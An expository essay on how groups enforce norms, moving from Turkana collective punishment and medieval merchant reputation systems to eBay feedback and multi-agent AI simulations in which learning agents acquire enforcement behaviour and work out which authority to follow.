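The Turkana case answers one version of Guala's objection by showing that gossip is not the only sanction small societies use. Turkana punishment is physical, comes largely from people other than a single victim, and supports cooperation among hundreds of men. But the Turkana regard a man who punishes single-handedly as a wrongdoer, so their case is not a real-life example of Fehr and Fischbacher's lone observer, and on this point it supports Guala.

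Researchers still disagree about whether punishing together is a burden for the punishers. Bowles, Boyd, Mathew and Richerson replied to Guala in 2012 with a comment titled *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*. But when ten age mates share the work of beating a man and have the community behind them, they may each give up very little. Mathew's stories did not measure how much. She argues that the Turkana punish collectively to make the punishment legitimate, and not merely because it is easier on the punishers. Both could be true, since a rule against punishing alone may have lasted partly because it kept punishers safe.

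*Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) discusses the Turkana in its account of partly institutionalised commitments, which fall between punishment by any bystander and enforcement by a publicly funded police force. This describes the Turkana better than either the laboratory game or the idea that small societies keep order through gossip alone. Some norms, such as the Derung harvest rule, need no punishment at all, though dividing grain according to custom is much less demanding than going on a raid.

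### What a member has to know

Suppose a young herder sees one of his age mates hide while the others fight. He is not entitled to beat the man just because he thinks he is a coward. The man may have been ill or guarding the path home, and it is up to the responsible group to judge him together. The herder therefore has to know whom the others will listen to. Hadfield says that elders and supreme courts have authority only because everyone knows that everyone else will look to them when deciding whom to punish.

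He must also know whether he is one of the people who should punish the offender. A coward's age mates punish cowardice, and the offended man's clan punishes adultery. Beating a coward can therefore be a duty for one man and an offence for his neighbour.

Then he has to predict what other people will do. If he speaks up, his age mates may join him or leave him to face the man alone. The man may accept the punishment or fight back, and bystanders will judge him by whether he deserved it. If the herder keeps quiet, people may think less of him. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that rules about enforcement vary substantially between societies, so an outsider could not safely guess all this from experience at home. Someone used to calling the police might think it proper to stay out of the matter, but a Turkana age mate who did so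 would be failing in his duty.

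## Merchants and online sellers: how reputation enforces honesty among strangers

A Turkana coward's age mates have herded and raided with him for years and will keep meeting him, but merchants in a large market often buy from strangers they may never see again. Whether a stranger deals honestly with them depends largely on what the stranger's later trading partners will find out about the deal.

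### When honesty pays

Suppose two merchants promise each other goods for later delivery. If both keep their promises, each earns 100. If one cheats, the cheat earns 200 and the honest partner loses 150. If both cheat, neither earns anything. As in Basu's game without the fine, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so if they trade only once, both cheat and miss out on the 100. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

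Now suppose that the same two merchants meet at every fair, and that each will stop trading for good with a partner who cheats. Cheating brings in an extra 100 once but loses 100 at every later fair. If δ is the discount factor, the lost trade is worth 100 × δ/(1 − δ) today. With δ at 0.8, as in the boycott example, that comes to 400, so honesty pays. In general, if h is the profit from an honest trade and g is the extra profit from cheating, a merchant stays honest when

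g ≤ h × δ/(1 − δ).

In this example, the condition holds whenever δ is at least one-half.

The result depends on how often the two meet. If they meet only at every tenth fair, δ between meetings falls to about 0.11, and their future trade is worth only 12. Either of them would give that up to gain 100 by cheating. But both trade with somebody at every fair. If all their other partners also refused to deal with a cheat, the loss would be 400 again, even if the victim never came back.

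*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) proves that the threat of punishment can keep traders honest even when they keep changing partners. A cheat must let the next merchant cheat him once and is then back in good standing, so the punishment is shorter than a permanent boycott. In the example, a cheat gains 100 today but loses 150 at the next fair instead of earning 100. After discounting, that difference of 250 is worth 200 today, twice the gain. A merchant who lets a cheat off is punished in the same way, much as the Turkana disapprove of a warrior who ignores another's cowardice.

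The next merchant can only do this if she knows what happened. Milgrom and colleagues also examined a market where no two traders meet twice and nobody learns about anyone else's trades. Cheating there doesn't affect a merchant's future, so everyone cheats at every opportunity. Telling every trader about every deal would restore honesty, but it would be far too expensive in a large market. Milgrom and colleagues therefore looked for an institution that could keep traders honest with much less information.

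### The law merchant

The *law merchant* was the body of commercial rules that traders are said to have developed in medieval Europe. Milgrom and colleagues also use the name for the judge in their model, which they based partly on the Champagne fairs in France, the centre of European trade around 1200. A merchant who sold poor cloth at a fair could be far away before the buyer noticed, so the judge in the model cannot seize goods or jail anyone, and can only hear cases and keep a record.

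Suppose it costs 25 to consult the record and 60 to bring a complaint, and the judge awards a victim 150. Each trade then has five steps.

| Step | What the merchants and the judge do | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Each merchant pays 25 to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment | A merchant who doesn't ask cannot complain later, so her partner will cheat her |
| Trade | They trade honestly if both records are clear, and otherwise do not trade | Cheating would gain 100 but lead to damages of 150 |
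| Complaint | A victim pays 60 to bring a case | She expects to receive 150 |
| Judgment | The judge establishes the facts and awards 150 if the complaint is valid | The basic model assumes an honest judge |
| Payment | The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge permanently records any refusal | Paying 150 preserves future trade worth 300 |

The 300 in the last row is the value of earning 75 (100 minus the query fee) at every later fair.

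The query step deals with a free-rider problem. Checking a partner's record helps deter cheating against everyone, so each merchant would like to leave the checking to others. The judge prevents this by hearing complaints only from merchants who made a query first, so a merchant who wants protection has to do her share of the checking.

The award must also be at least 100 to deter cheating and at least 60 to make a complaint worthwhile, but no more than 300. If the judge awarded 400, a cheat would do better to leave the market than to pay. The victim would foresee this and not bring a case, so later partners would never hear about the cheating. An award that large would therefore protect merchants less than one within the limit. Fines are also harder to use when merchants live far apart and hold their wealth in land or family connections, which lose much of their value when transferred.

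Within these limits, the system can work even in very unfavourable conditions. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, the query costs a third of the honest profit, and a complaint costs three times that profit. Half the value of any damages is lost in payment. Merchants still stay honest if δ is at least 0.9.

Hadfield and Weingast's guild only had to classify conduct that every buyer could see. The judge here also informs people who did not see the conduct. A merchant only has to learn whether a stranger has an unpaid judgment.

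This lets the judge attempt extortion by threatening to report a false judgment against an honest merchant unless she pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants may refuse if they expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand again. The judge then gets no bribe and loses his fee. Bribes from merchants who really do have unpaid judgments are harder to prevent, because both the merchant and the judge gain from hiding the judgment, and Milgrom and colleagues did not solve that problem.

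### Courts or reputation?

Historians dispute how well this model fits the fairs. Milgrom and colleagues pointed out that the fairs controlled who could enter, so a merchant could presume that anyone inside was in good standing. But the economist Jeremy Edwards and the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie found that public institutions enforced the contracts. Their paper *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* also attributes both the success and the decline of the fairs to the policies of the public authorities. According to a column republished by Naked Capitalism (2015), the fairs had no private judges, and a public court operated throughout each one. According to Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, some researchers even doubt that the law merchant existed as a legal code.

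The mathematics depends on whether the court could reach a merchant who had left, not on who employed the judge, and Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the judge might be a local official. The historical criticism is a bigger problem for the broader claim that large-scale trade can manage without public courts, because the fairs were a leading example of such trade.

Another influential example comes from the economist Avner Greif, who studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean whose letters survived in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom. A merchant would ship goods to an agent in a distant port, who could easily lie about the price they sold for. Greif argued that the Maghribis formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, shared news by letter and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a fellow member. Klein (2008), in *Did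 Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*, summarises Greif's account as a network held together by close social ties, repeated dealings and careful records, without help from the state.

Greif also explained why a merchant would refuse to hire an agent who had cheated somebody else. Merchants keep agents honest by paying them enough that they want to keep the job. An agent with a clean record who cheats loses both his current job and his chance of later ones. A known cheat has already lost that chance, so he has less to lose and would need higher pay to stay honest. Merchants therefore refuse him out of self-interest, even if they have no desire to punish him and no fear that others will punish them for being lenient.

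Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, re-examined Greif's cases and concluded that none of them shows that the exclusive coalition he described existed. They found that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with agents. Some traders did have a network of trusted associates who helped with enforcement, but Edwards and Ogilvie do not accept this as evidence of such a coalition. Greif had already answered an earlier version of their paper in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He objected that they relied on legal actions unrelated to trade. He also used quantitative and documentary evidence to argue that courts played only a marginal role in long-distance business.

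Both sides accept that informal ties helped keep agents honest, but they dispute how much, and whether the whole community took part. Counting lawsuits or boycotts in the letters may not settle this, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. In the law merchant model, everyone is honest because of the court, and nobody ever brings a case. A shortage of lawsuits could therefore mean either that the courts were irrelevant or that they were effective, and the same is true of boycotts. Better evidence would come from agents subject to only one kind of sanction, such as an outsider whom a court could summon but who did not depend on Maghribi employers.

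### Helping people who help others

Besides trade, reputation can support help that the recipient never repays. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled this with random pairs of players who are very unlikely to meet again. One player in each pair can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. Every player has an image score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player has a threshold and helps only players whose score reaches it.

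In one simulation, 100 players had an average of 2.5 interactions per generation. Each player helped only those whose score was at or above the player's own threshold. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring, who inherited their threshold. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of zero, so they helped newcomers and anyone else whose score had not fallen below zero.

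A simple case shows how much people have to know about one another. Suppose a woman can help a stranger today and will need help herself once later. Everybody helps unless they know that the person asking has refused someone. Let q be the probability that her future helper knows what she did. If she helps today, she pays c and later receives b. If she refuses, she saves c but still receives b with probability 1 − q, because the helper may not have heard. Helping therefore pays only if qb > c, or

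q > c/b.

If helping takes 10 points from the helper and gives the recipient 50, more than 20% of potential helpers must know a person's record for cooperation to last. Nowak and Sigmund derived the same threshold as a necessary condition in their model, but meeting it doesn't guarantee lasting cooperation. When they let offspring occasionally adopt a different strategy, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. People who helped everyone gradually became common, which allowed people who helped nobody to thrive.

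Image scoring is also flawed because it treats every refusal alike. Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben, who never helps anyone. Her score falls, so Carla may refuse to help Ana, and then Carla's score falls too. Ana would have done better to help Ben and keep her good name. People who lose their reputation by sanctioning those who deserve it have a reason to stop.

A better rule would take into account who was asking. Ana could justifiably refuse Ben without losing standing, but she would lose standing if she refused a generous person. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) reviews work on rules based partly on the recipient's standing and, in some cases, the donor's. Only eight of these rules support cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies, and all eight distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. The Turkana similarly distinguish punishing a coward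 from punishing an innocent man.

Such a rule requires more information. To judge Ana, Carla has to know Ben's standing, which depends on whom Ben refused and what those people had done. Carla and Ana must also agree about Ben. If Carla wrongly thinks he is generous, she will hold Ana's refusal against her, and people who rely on Ana will then disagree with Carla. Nowak and Sigmund warn that such errors can undermine cooperation when people keep private opinions of one another. Gossip may align those opinions, but people can also use it to spread false rumours. A public record like the law merchant's avoids much of this difficulty, because Carla only has to check whether Ben had an unpaid judgment when Ana turned him away.

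Laboratory results fit part of this theory. In experiments that Nowak and Sigmund reviewed, people gave more when they knew others would see their record. In one experiment, people gave more when they knew what their partner had last done, and still more when they also knew the score of the person the partner had helped or refused. But some players were generous even when nobody would learn of it, so concern for reputation cannot explain all the giving.

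### What a good record is worth on eBay

The auction site eBay gave strangers a record of one another without a judge to decide disputes. After a sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative and add a short comment. In the early 2000s, each listing displayed the seller's net score, the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

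Sellers with high scores tended to get better prices, but they may also have written better listings or answered questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, separated these effects by working with a postcard dealer who had a score above 2,000. The dealer prepared matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards. A random device assigned one lot in each pair to his usual name and the other to one of seven new names. He gave the same service under every name.

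Across 198 pairs, the dealer sold 63% of the lots under his established name and 56% under the new names. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate was only just statistically significant. Some of the difference may have come from loyal customers rather than the public score, because the dealer's earlier buyers accounted for 24% of the bidding on the established seller's lots and 11% on the others.

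A seller who takes $15 and sends nothing gains at most $15. If cheating once destroyed his good name, he would lose the $1.23 premium on each lot, which would add up to $15 over his next 12 or 13 sales. A dealer who lists dozens of lots a week would therefore have a strong reason to stay honest.

But one or two complaints may do little damage. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new sellers and left one or two negative comments for each. The dealer then sold 35 more matched pairs. Sellers with complaints sold 14 lots and sellers without them sold 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect. The researchers think most buyers looked only at the net score and did not click through to the comments. A later study by Cabral and Hortaçsu supports this explanation, since it found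 that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

Those buyers were overlooking useful information. Resnick and colleagues examined a day of eBay sales in 1999 by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings. Sellers with no earlier neutral or negative rating received such a rating in 0.71% of these sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers who already had one.

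Only half of buyers left any feedback, and sellers received a negative rating just 1% of the time. This could mean that nearly all sellers were honest, or that unhappy buyers kept quiet. *Rating inflation* occurs when people give good ratings so freely that a high score no longer separates good sellers from mediocre ones. As one sign of it, Friedman and Resnick (2001) mention in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had urged users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it. Users were apparently holding back because they feared that the seller would retaliate with a negative rating.

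An honest complaint on eBay mainly helped later buyers, while the person who made it risked retaliation and got nothing back. Under the law merchant, victims had a reason to come forward because they could win damages. The judge also applied one standard to every case, while eBay added up ratings from buyers who might have judged the same conduct differently.

### Starting again under a new name

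Even an accurate record is of little use if a cheat can discard it. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who gained sympathy in an online eating-disorder group with invented stories. When members found out and drove her away, she deceived other support groups.

They analysed the problem with a game much like the merchants' game, except that the victim of cheating loses 100 instead of 150. Some players leave after each round and newcomers take their place. A cheat gains an extra 100 in one round. If nobody can change names, the next partner can punish him by making him lose 100 instead of earning 100, which leaves him 200 worse off in that round. This is usually enough to keep everyone honest. If players can change names freely, the cheat returns as a newcomer and escapes the punishment.

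The other players can remove the temptation to cheat and then take a new name by treating all newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues": established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A cheat then gains nothing by taking a new name, because he would be treated as a newcomer again. But honest newcomers are cheated too, and total earnings fall by about 5%.

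Players could avoid most of these losses by mistreating newcomers only after somebody had cheated in the previous round. This works if nobody makes a mistake, but in a large group somebody nearly always does. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than always mistreating newcomers.

Online traders had already developed such customs. When two people traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send first and hope the other would reciprocate. New eBay sellers accept lower prices, which can work the same way. Outside markets, the burden on newcomers may be suspicion. After a person who claimed to be 15 deceived an online group for parents of premature babies, members began checking whether newcomers really were such parents, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off.

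An entry fee could replace the dues, since a cheat would have to pay it for every new name. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest people who are poorer. Banning anonymity would also work, but people might avoid a support group for AIDS patients for fear of exposure.

Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one pseudonym per community for life. They explain the cryptography with an analogy. An applicant writes her pseudonym on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper. An intermediary checks who she is and that she has not applied before, then signs the outside, and the signature copies through onto the sheet. She can prove that her pseudonym is genuine, although the intermediary has never seen it. The method depends on the intermediary refusing second applications, and if an applicant uses her pseudonym immediately, the timing may reveal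 who she is. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure* suggests that reliable IDs could similarly make reputation more workable among AI agents.

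## Simulated groups: rules without a purpose and rival institutions

In a simulated group, researchers can change a single rule and keep everything else the same. They can't rerun the Champagne fairs with a different judge, or give the Turkana one more taboo to see whether they enforce their other rules better. Hadfield, her collaborators and researchers at the AI company DeepMind have used simulated groups since 2018 to study how a member finds out whether its group enforces rules at all, learns to punish, and works out which authority the others listen to.

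### The arrows of the Awá

The Awá are hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses them to show that many rules have no practical purpose. The men smoke every part of an arrow over a grill, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. They also make far more arrows than they need. On nine trips that ethnographers recorded, they carried 402 arrows, used nine, and shot most of their game with shotguns.

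An AI system that learned to make arrows by watching the Awá might drop the steps that don't help an arrow fly, and so break their rules. One Awá man makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and 2.3 metres long, when the usual maximum is 1.7. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. The ethnographers regard his arrows as one sign of this estrangement, so the arrows may not have caused it.

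Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast silly rules like these with important ones, such as speed limits, where one person's compliance directly benefits someone else. A rule that is silly in this sense can still matter to the people who follow it. The Awá, for example, take their bright feathers seriously and associate them with spirits and ancestors. Following and enforcing silly rules takes time and goodwill, so one would expect groups with fewer of them to do better.

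### How silly rules reveal whether a group enforces anything

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that silly rules exist because they give members information. Suppose the care home described earlier has an important rule that nobody leaves a colleague to lift a resident alone. The new employee wants to know whether her colleagues would object if somebody left her to lift alone. If they wouldn't, she would rather work elsewhere. Such incidents are rare, so she could wait a long time to find out. But people stand in the wrong place in the snack queue every day. If her colleagues correct those people, her colleagues probably enforce the lifting rule too.

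We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to calculate how much faster she learns this way. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 60% or 40% of her colleagues enforce the home's rules. Each time she sees a colleague enforce a rule, the odds that the figure is 60% rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each time she sees a colleague let a violation pass, those odds fall by the same factor.

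To be 95% sure, she needs odds of 19 to 1. Seven factors of 1.5 multiply to about 17 and eight to about 26, so she must see eight more colleagues enforce a rule than let a violation pass. In the better home, this lead grows by an average of 0.2 per incident (0.6 minus 0.4), so she needs to see about 40 incidents.

| Rules in the home | Incidents per week | Weeks until she has seen 40 | Lifting incidents in that time |
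|---|---|---|---|
| The lifting rule only | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| The lifting rule and many silly rules | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The last column matters most in a bad home. Suppose she is left to lift in half of the lifting incidents, and gains 1 point if a colleague steps in and loses 1 if not. In a home where 40% enforce the rules, she loses an average of 0.2 points each time this happens. Before she knew enough to leave, she would lose about 4 points if lifting were the only rule, but 0.4 if there were also many silly rules.

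The model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is similar. Each encounter involves two members of a group and an outsider who may break a rule. One member is the possible victim and the other is a bystander, who either always punishes violations or never does. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule the victim gains or loses a point, and under a silly rule nothing happens to her. Members can leave the group for good at any time and receive zero from then on, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Silly encounters occur in addition to the important ones.

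Punishers also give up a small part of their payoff in every encounter to show that they are willing to punish. Without this loss, more silly rules are always better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that as the share of silly encounters approaches 100%, a member who starts out not knowing the number of punishers does as well as one who knew it from the start.

To see what happens when signaling loses a punisher points, they simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings. They first gave members firm and correct beliefs, as though each had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules then did only harm. If nine encounters in ten are silly, a punisher has to signal ten times for every important encounter. At 0.02 points per signal, she loses 0.2 points and gains only 0.1 on average from the important encounter. With this loss per signal, groups with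 many silly rules collapsed quickly, and groups with the fewest kept their members.

The results changed when the researchers made members less confident in their beliefs. Members still correctly estimated that 60% of the group were punishers, but held this belief as weakly as if they had met only two people. One encounter with a non-punisher would cut such a member's estimate to 40%, compared with 59% for a confident member. When signaling reduced payoffs only slightly, about three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of encounters involved silly rules survived for 250 periods, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. A doubtful member loses little by staying to observe more encounters when most of them have nothing at stake.

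Silly rules also helped members leave groups that were no longer worth belonging to. When the researchers cut the true share of punishers to 40%, most groups with many silly rules broke up after a few periods, while groups with fewer took much longer.

All of this assumes that people who enforce one rule also enforce the others. Colleagues may be strict about the snack queue because it is easy, but look away when a manager leaves somebody to lift alone. An employee who saw them enforce the queue would then wrongly expect them to object to the lifting. Among the Turkana, different people punish different offences, so a herder who sees age mates beat a coward learns little about how a clan will respond to adultery.

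If the assumption holds, AI agents could weaken a group without harming anyone directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if large numbers of self-driving cars joined human traffic and ignored its silly rules. Drivers would have fewer chances to see one another enforce a rule, and might become less sure that anyone enforces the important ones. The researchers also expect an agent that can tell silly rules from important ones to make better choices when it cannot follow every rule, because it can give up the silly ones first.

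### The harmless berry that nobody may eat

Group members in the 2018 model know the rules and how to punish from the start. The agents in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) start without this knowledge. An early version of the paper appeared in 2020 as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*.

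The agents learned by reinforcement, trying actions and gradually doing more of whatever earned points. Each had its own neural network and saw the world as a small grid of coloured squares. It could move, turn and fire a "punishing beam" at a nearby agent. At first the agents acted at random. Each population had 12 agents, and eight of them played together in each episode of 1,000 steps.

An agent earned 4 points for each berry it ate. One colour of berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, any berries it ate were worth only 1 point each. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it could not easily tell which one had caused the loss, a difficulty researchers call a *credit assignment problem*. People face the same problem with maize. Eating it without first soaking it in an alkaline solution damages health over a long period, and many societies that depend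 on maize soak it without knowing why.

Köster and colleagues compared a version of this world with no rules, one where the poisonous berry was taboo, and one where both the poisonous berry and a harmless one were taboo. An agent that ate a taboo berry was marked by a change of colour that only the other agents could see. An agent that fired the beam at another lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target was marked, the punisher also received the 35 points the target lost, for a net gain of 15.

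The agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules. They did learn to avoid it under either set of taboos, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effect. After the early stages of learning, the groups with taboos also earned more in total than the groups without rules, even after subtracting the losses from punishing.

Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with one taboo to 15 with an extra, pointless taboo. The populations with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for making ten comparisons.

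The researchers attribute the advantage to practice. An agent must learn to avoid each colour of taboo berry separately, but to punish, it notices, chases and aims at a marked agent in the same way whichever berry that agent ate. A second taboo produces more marked agents early on, so everyone gets more practice at punishing. Once punishment is quick and reliable, an agent that eats the poisonous berry loses points almost at once and can more easily connect the loss with the berry.

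The agents learned in an order that fits this account. They first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then punished marked ones more often, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. By the later stages, groups with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one, although their world contained twice as many.

Köster and colleagues also tested agents one at a time, in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents from the groups with two taboos punished the marked agent sooner and avoided the poisonous berry more. This is stronger evidence than the group results, because the rest of the group could not influence the outcome. The link between early punishing and later avoidance was less consistent. Populations with one taboo that punished more early on tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was −0.39,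 which could be due to chance with only 15 populations.

The extra taboo makes agents pass up good food and exposes them to punishment for eating a harmless berry. Every punishment of a marked agent lowers the group's total score by 20 points. A poisoned agent loses 3 points per berry, so a punishment for eating poison makes up for this loss if it leads agents to eat about seven berries at full value that they would otherwise have eaten while poisoned. A punishment for eating the harmless berry prevents no poisoning, so the group recovers the 20 points only if enforcing this taboo makes agents better at enforcing the one against poison.

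The gain was also temporary. By the last periods, earnings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group, so the silly rule made learning faster without making trained groups richer. That could still matter to a human group, which always has children and newcomers who are learning.

A second important rule would presumably have given the agents the same practice and also protected them from something. The experiment therefore supports having more rules to practise on, and a silly rule is useful mainly when a group has few important rules or people seldom break them. Köster and colleagues also caution that a benefit in the simulation doesn't prove that silly rules in human societies evolved for this reason.

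### Agents that learn the rule from one another's punishments

Köster and colleagues decided in advance which berries were taboo, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), whether an act is a violation depends entirely on whether the group has punished similar acts before. All agents can see a record of those punishments. The researchers compare the record to gossip, or to a database in which cars store each time one driver could have honked at another and whether the driver did.

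The system works in four steps:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired.
2. Each agent uses the record to train its own *classifier*, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that a member of the group would punish.
3. An agent that zaps somebody gets a bonus if its classifier put that probability at 50% or more. Otherwise it pays a penalty, which was twice the bonus in the main experiments. Holding fire earns nothing either way.
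4. Being zapped is unpleasant, so agents learn to avoid whatever the others punish.

This record covers kinds of conduct, whereas the eBay record from the early 2000s covered particular sellers. An agent can therefore use this record to learn the rules but not to choose a partner.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the system in two games. In the harvest game, 16 agents could plant and eat red, green or blue berries. Each colour ripened faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by agreeing on one. Half of the agents got twice as many points from red berries as from the others, and half got twice as many from green, so none preferred blue. Every agent also preferred eating to planting. The agents therefore disagreed about which colour to plant and were tempted to leave the planting to others. In the second game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean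 up so that apples would grow.

An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and turned grey when it ate, so the others could see who had been planting and which colour. The researchers compare this to the chocolate left on a child's face after she has stolen a cookie.

Over 20 runs of the harvest game, groups with the classifier filled an average of more than half of the field with a single colour. They also earned more than groups that used the same learning method without it, even after subtracting the losses from being punished. Ten runs of the cleaning game gave a similar result. The improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped, because the number of zaps stayed about the same in the harvest game and rose in the cleaning game.

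Vinitsky and colleagues call the process a "bandwagon" effect. While the agents are still acting at random, they may happen to zap those who plant green slightly more often than those who plant red. The classifiers learn this pattern, and the agents earn bonuses for following it. The record then contains even more punishments for planting green, and soon hardly any agents plant green.

But from a random start, a group could settle on any colour. Some settled on blue, which no agent preferred, and stayed there. Switching to red or green would have made half the agents better off and the other half no worse off, but an agent that planted either colour risked punishment from its neighbours.

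The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When agents could learn only from punishments they had personally seen, groups still did better than without a classifier, but not as well as with the public record. Earnings fell slightly when the penalty for a wrong punishment was no larger than the bonus for a right one.

The classifiers also had to stop learning at a fixed point, 50 million steps into training in the main experiments. If they kept learning, earnings in the cleaning game rose sharply and then quickly fell. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why. One possibility is that once agents stop misbehaving, the record gains no new examples of anyone punishing the behaviour, so the classifiers stop labelling it as wrong and it returns.

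Freezing the classifier is a serious limitation in a model of human groups, because an agent can then no longer learn that its group's rules have changed. Turkana herders, for example, could allow a charge for well water one year and forbid it the next.

### Putting the rule on display

*Altared Environments* uses a version of the same harvest game to test what an institution adds. The middle of the field has an "altar", a patch that displays the colour everyone is supposed to plant. An agent that steps on it keeps the colour in memory. The name refers to the idea that sacred places once served as authoritative sources of rules.

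Sixteen agents played under three conditions. In one, they could zap each other freely without gaining or losing points. In another, a hidden rule required agents to be red, and an agent earned 10 points for zapping anyone who was not red and lost 10 for zapping anyone who was red. The third condition kept this rule and scoring and added an altar that displayed red. In all three, the target of a zap lost 10 points.

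Agents that could punish freely never agreed on a colour. Groups with the hidden rule or the altar made more than 95% of the field red. The groups with the altar earned more throughout training, excluding rewards for punishing, and fewer of their members relied on others to plant. They also punished correctly increasingly often during training, while agents with the hidden rule largely stopped punishing. An agent can be tempted to stop planting once the field is red, so a group still needs enforcement then.

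However, the altar displayed red throughout, so an agent could have learned to punish everyone who was not red without consulting it. To show that agents had learned to read the institution, the researchers would have to change the display and see whether the punishments changed with it. They leave this to future work, along with the problem of several altars that contradict one another.

### Which chieftain to follow

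A newcomer often meets several people who claim to speak for the group. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers needed a single institution because otherwise one buyer might follow the guild and another the bishop. A newcomer to their market would have to find out which one the buyers had settled on.

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, gave this problem to agents built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. These agents can talk and already know what a chieftain is, so they don't have to start from coloured squares. A GPT-4 agent joins a farming village called Skymeadow, where villagers can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The newcomer knows that the village does better if everyone picks the same fruit, and is told to "be a good citizen". The other villagers follow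 a fixed program and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. The newcomer has to work out from their behaviour which chieftain to follow.

The researchers added a *normative module* to the newcomer, which guides its decisions as follows:

1. The language model suggests possible actions, such as picking apples or picking plums.
2. For each action, the module asks the model whether the villagers would criticise it and whether each chieftain would.
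3. The module gives more weight to chieftains whose judgements agree with those of the villagers.
4. The newcomer chooses its action by the criticism it expects under the judgements of the chieftains with the most weight.

The third step uses the Weighted Majority Algorithm, a 1994 method for learning which of several advisers to trust. Suppose three chieftains call for apples, bananas and plums, and the villagers criticise everyone who doesn't pick apples. Each chieftain starts with a weight of 1, and the module halves the weight of any chieftain who disagrees with the villagers. After three rounds, the other two chieftains have weights of one-eighth each, while the apple chieftain still has a weight of 1, which is 80% of the total. The newcomer doesn't need to know the chieftains' titles or how good their arguments are.

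In one experiment, the village's only chieftain called for apples, but the villagers picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. With five villagers, a newcomer with the module almost completely stopped picking apples, while a newcomer without it went on picking many despite the criticism. When there was only one other villager, even the newcomer with the module often obeyed the chieftain. Sarkar and colleagues think this is reasonable, since one villager's opinion is weak evidence of what a community thinks.

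The other experiment had several chieftains, and all the villagers followed the same one, who called for apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every variation. Without the module, the newcomer often failed to settle on apples, especially when few villagers could criticise it.

In this comparison, GPT-4 did not reliably use the evidence it was given unless something directed its attention to who was criticising whom. The test was otherwise easy because the villagers never disagreed with one another. A real newcomer may find that half the village follows one chieftain and half another, or that people follow one on farming and another on marriage. The researchers also ran each variation only three times.

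Sarkar and colleagues' sample dialogue also shows why a newcomer should watch what people do. A chieftain named Ophilia calls for apples every half hour. Alice and three other villagers reply that the elders taught them to value diversity in the harvest, and then nearly all of them pick bananas.

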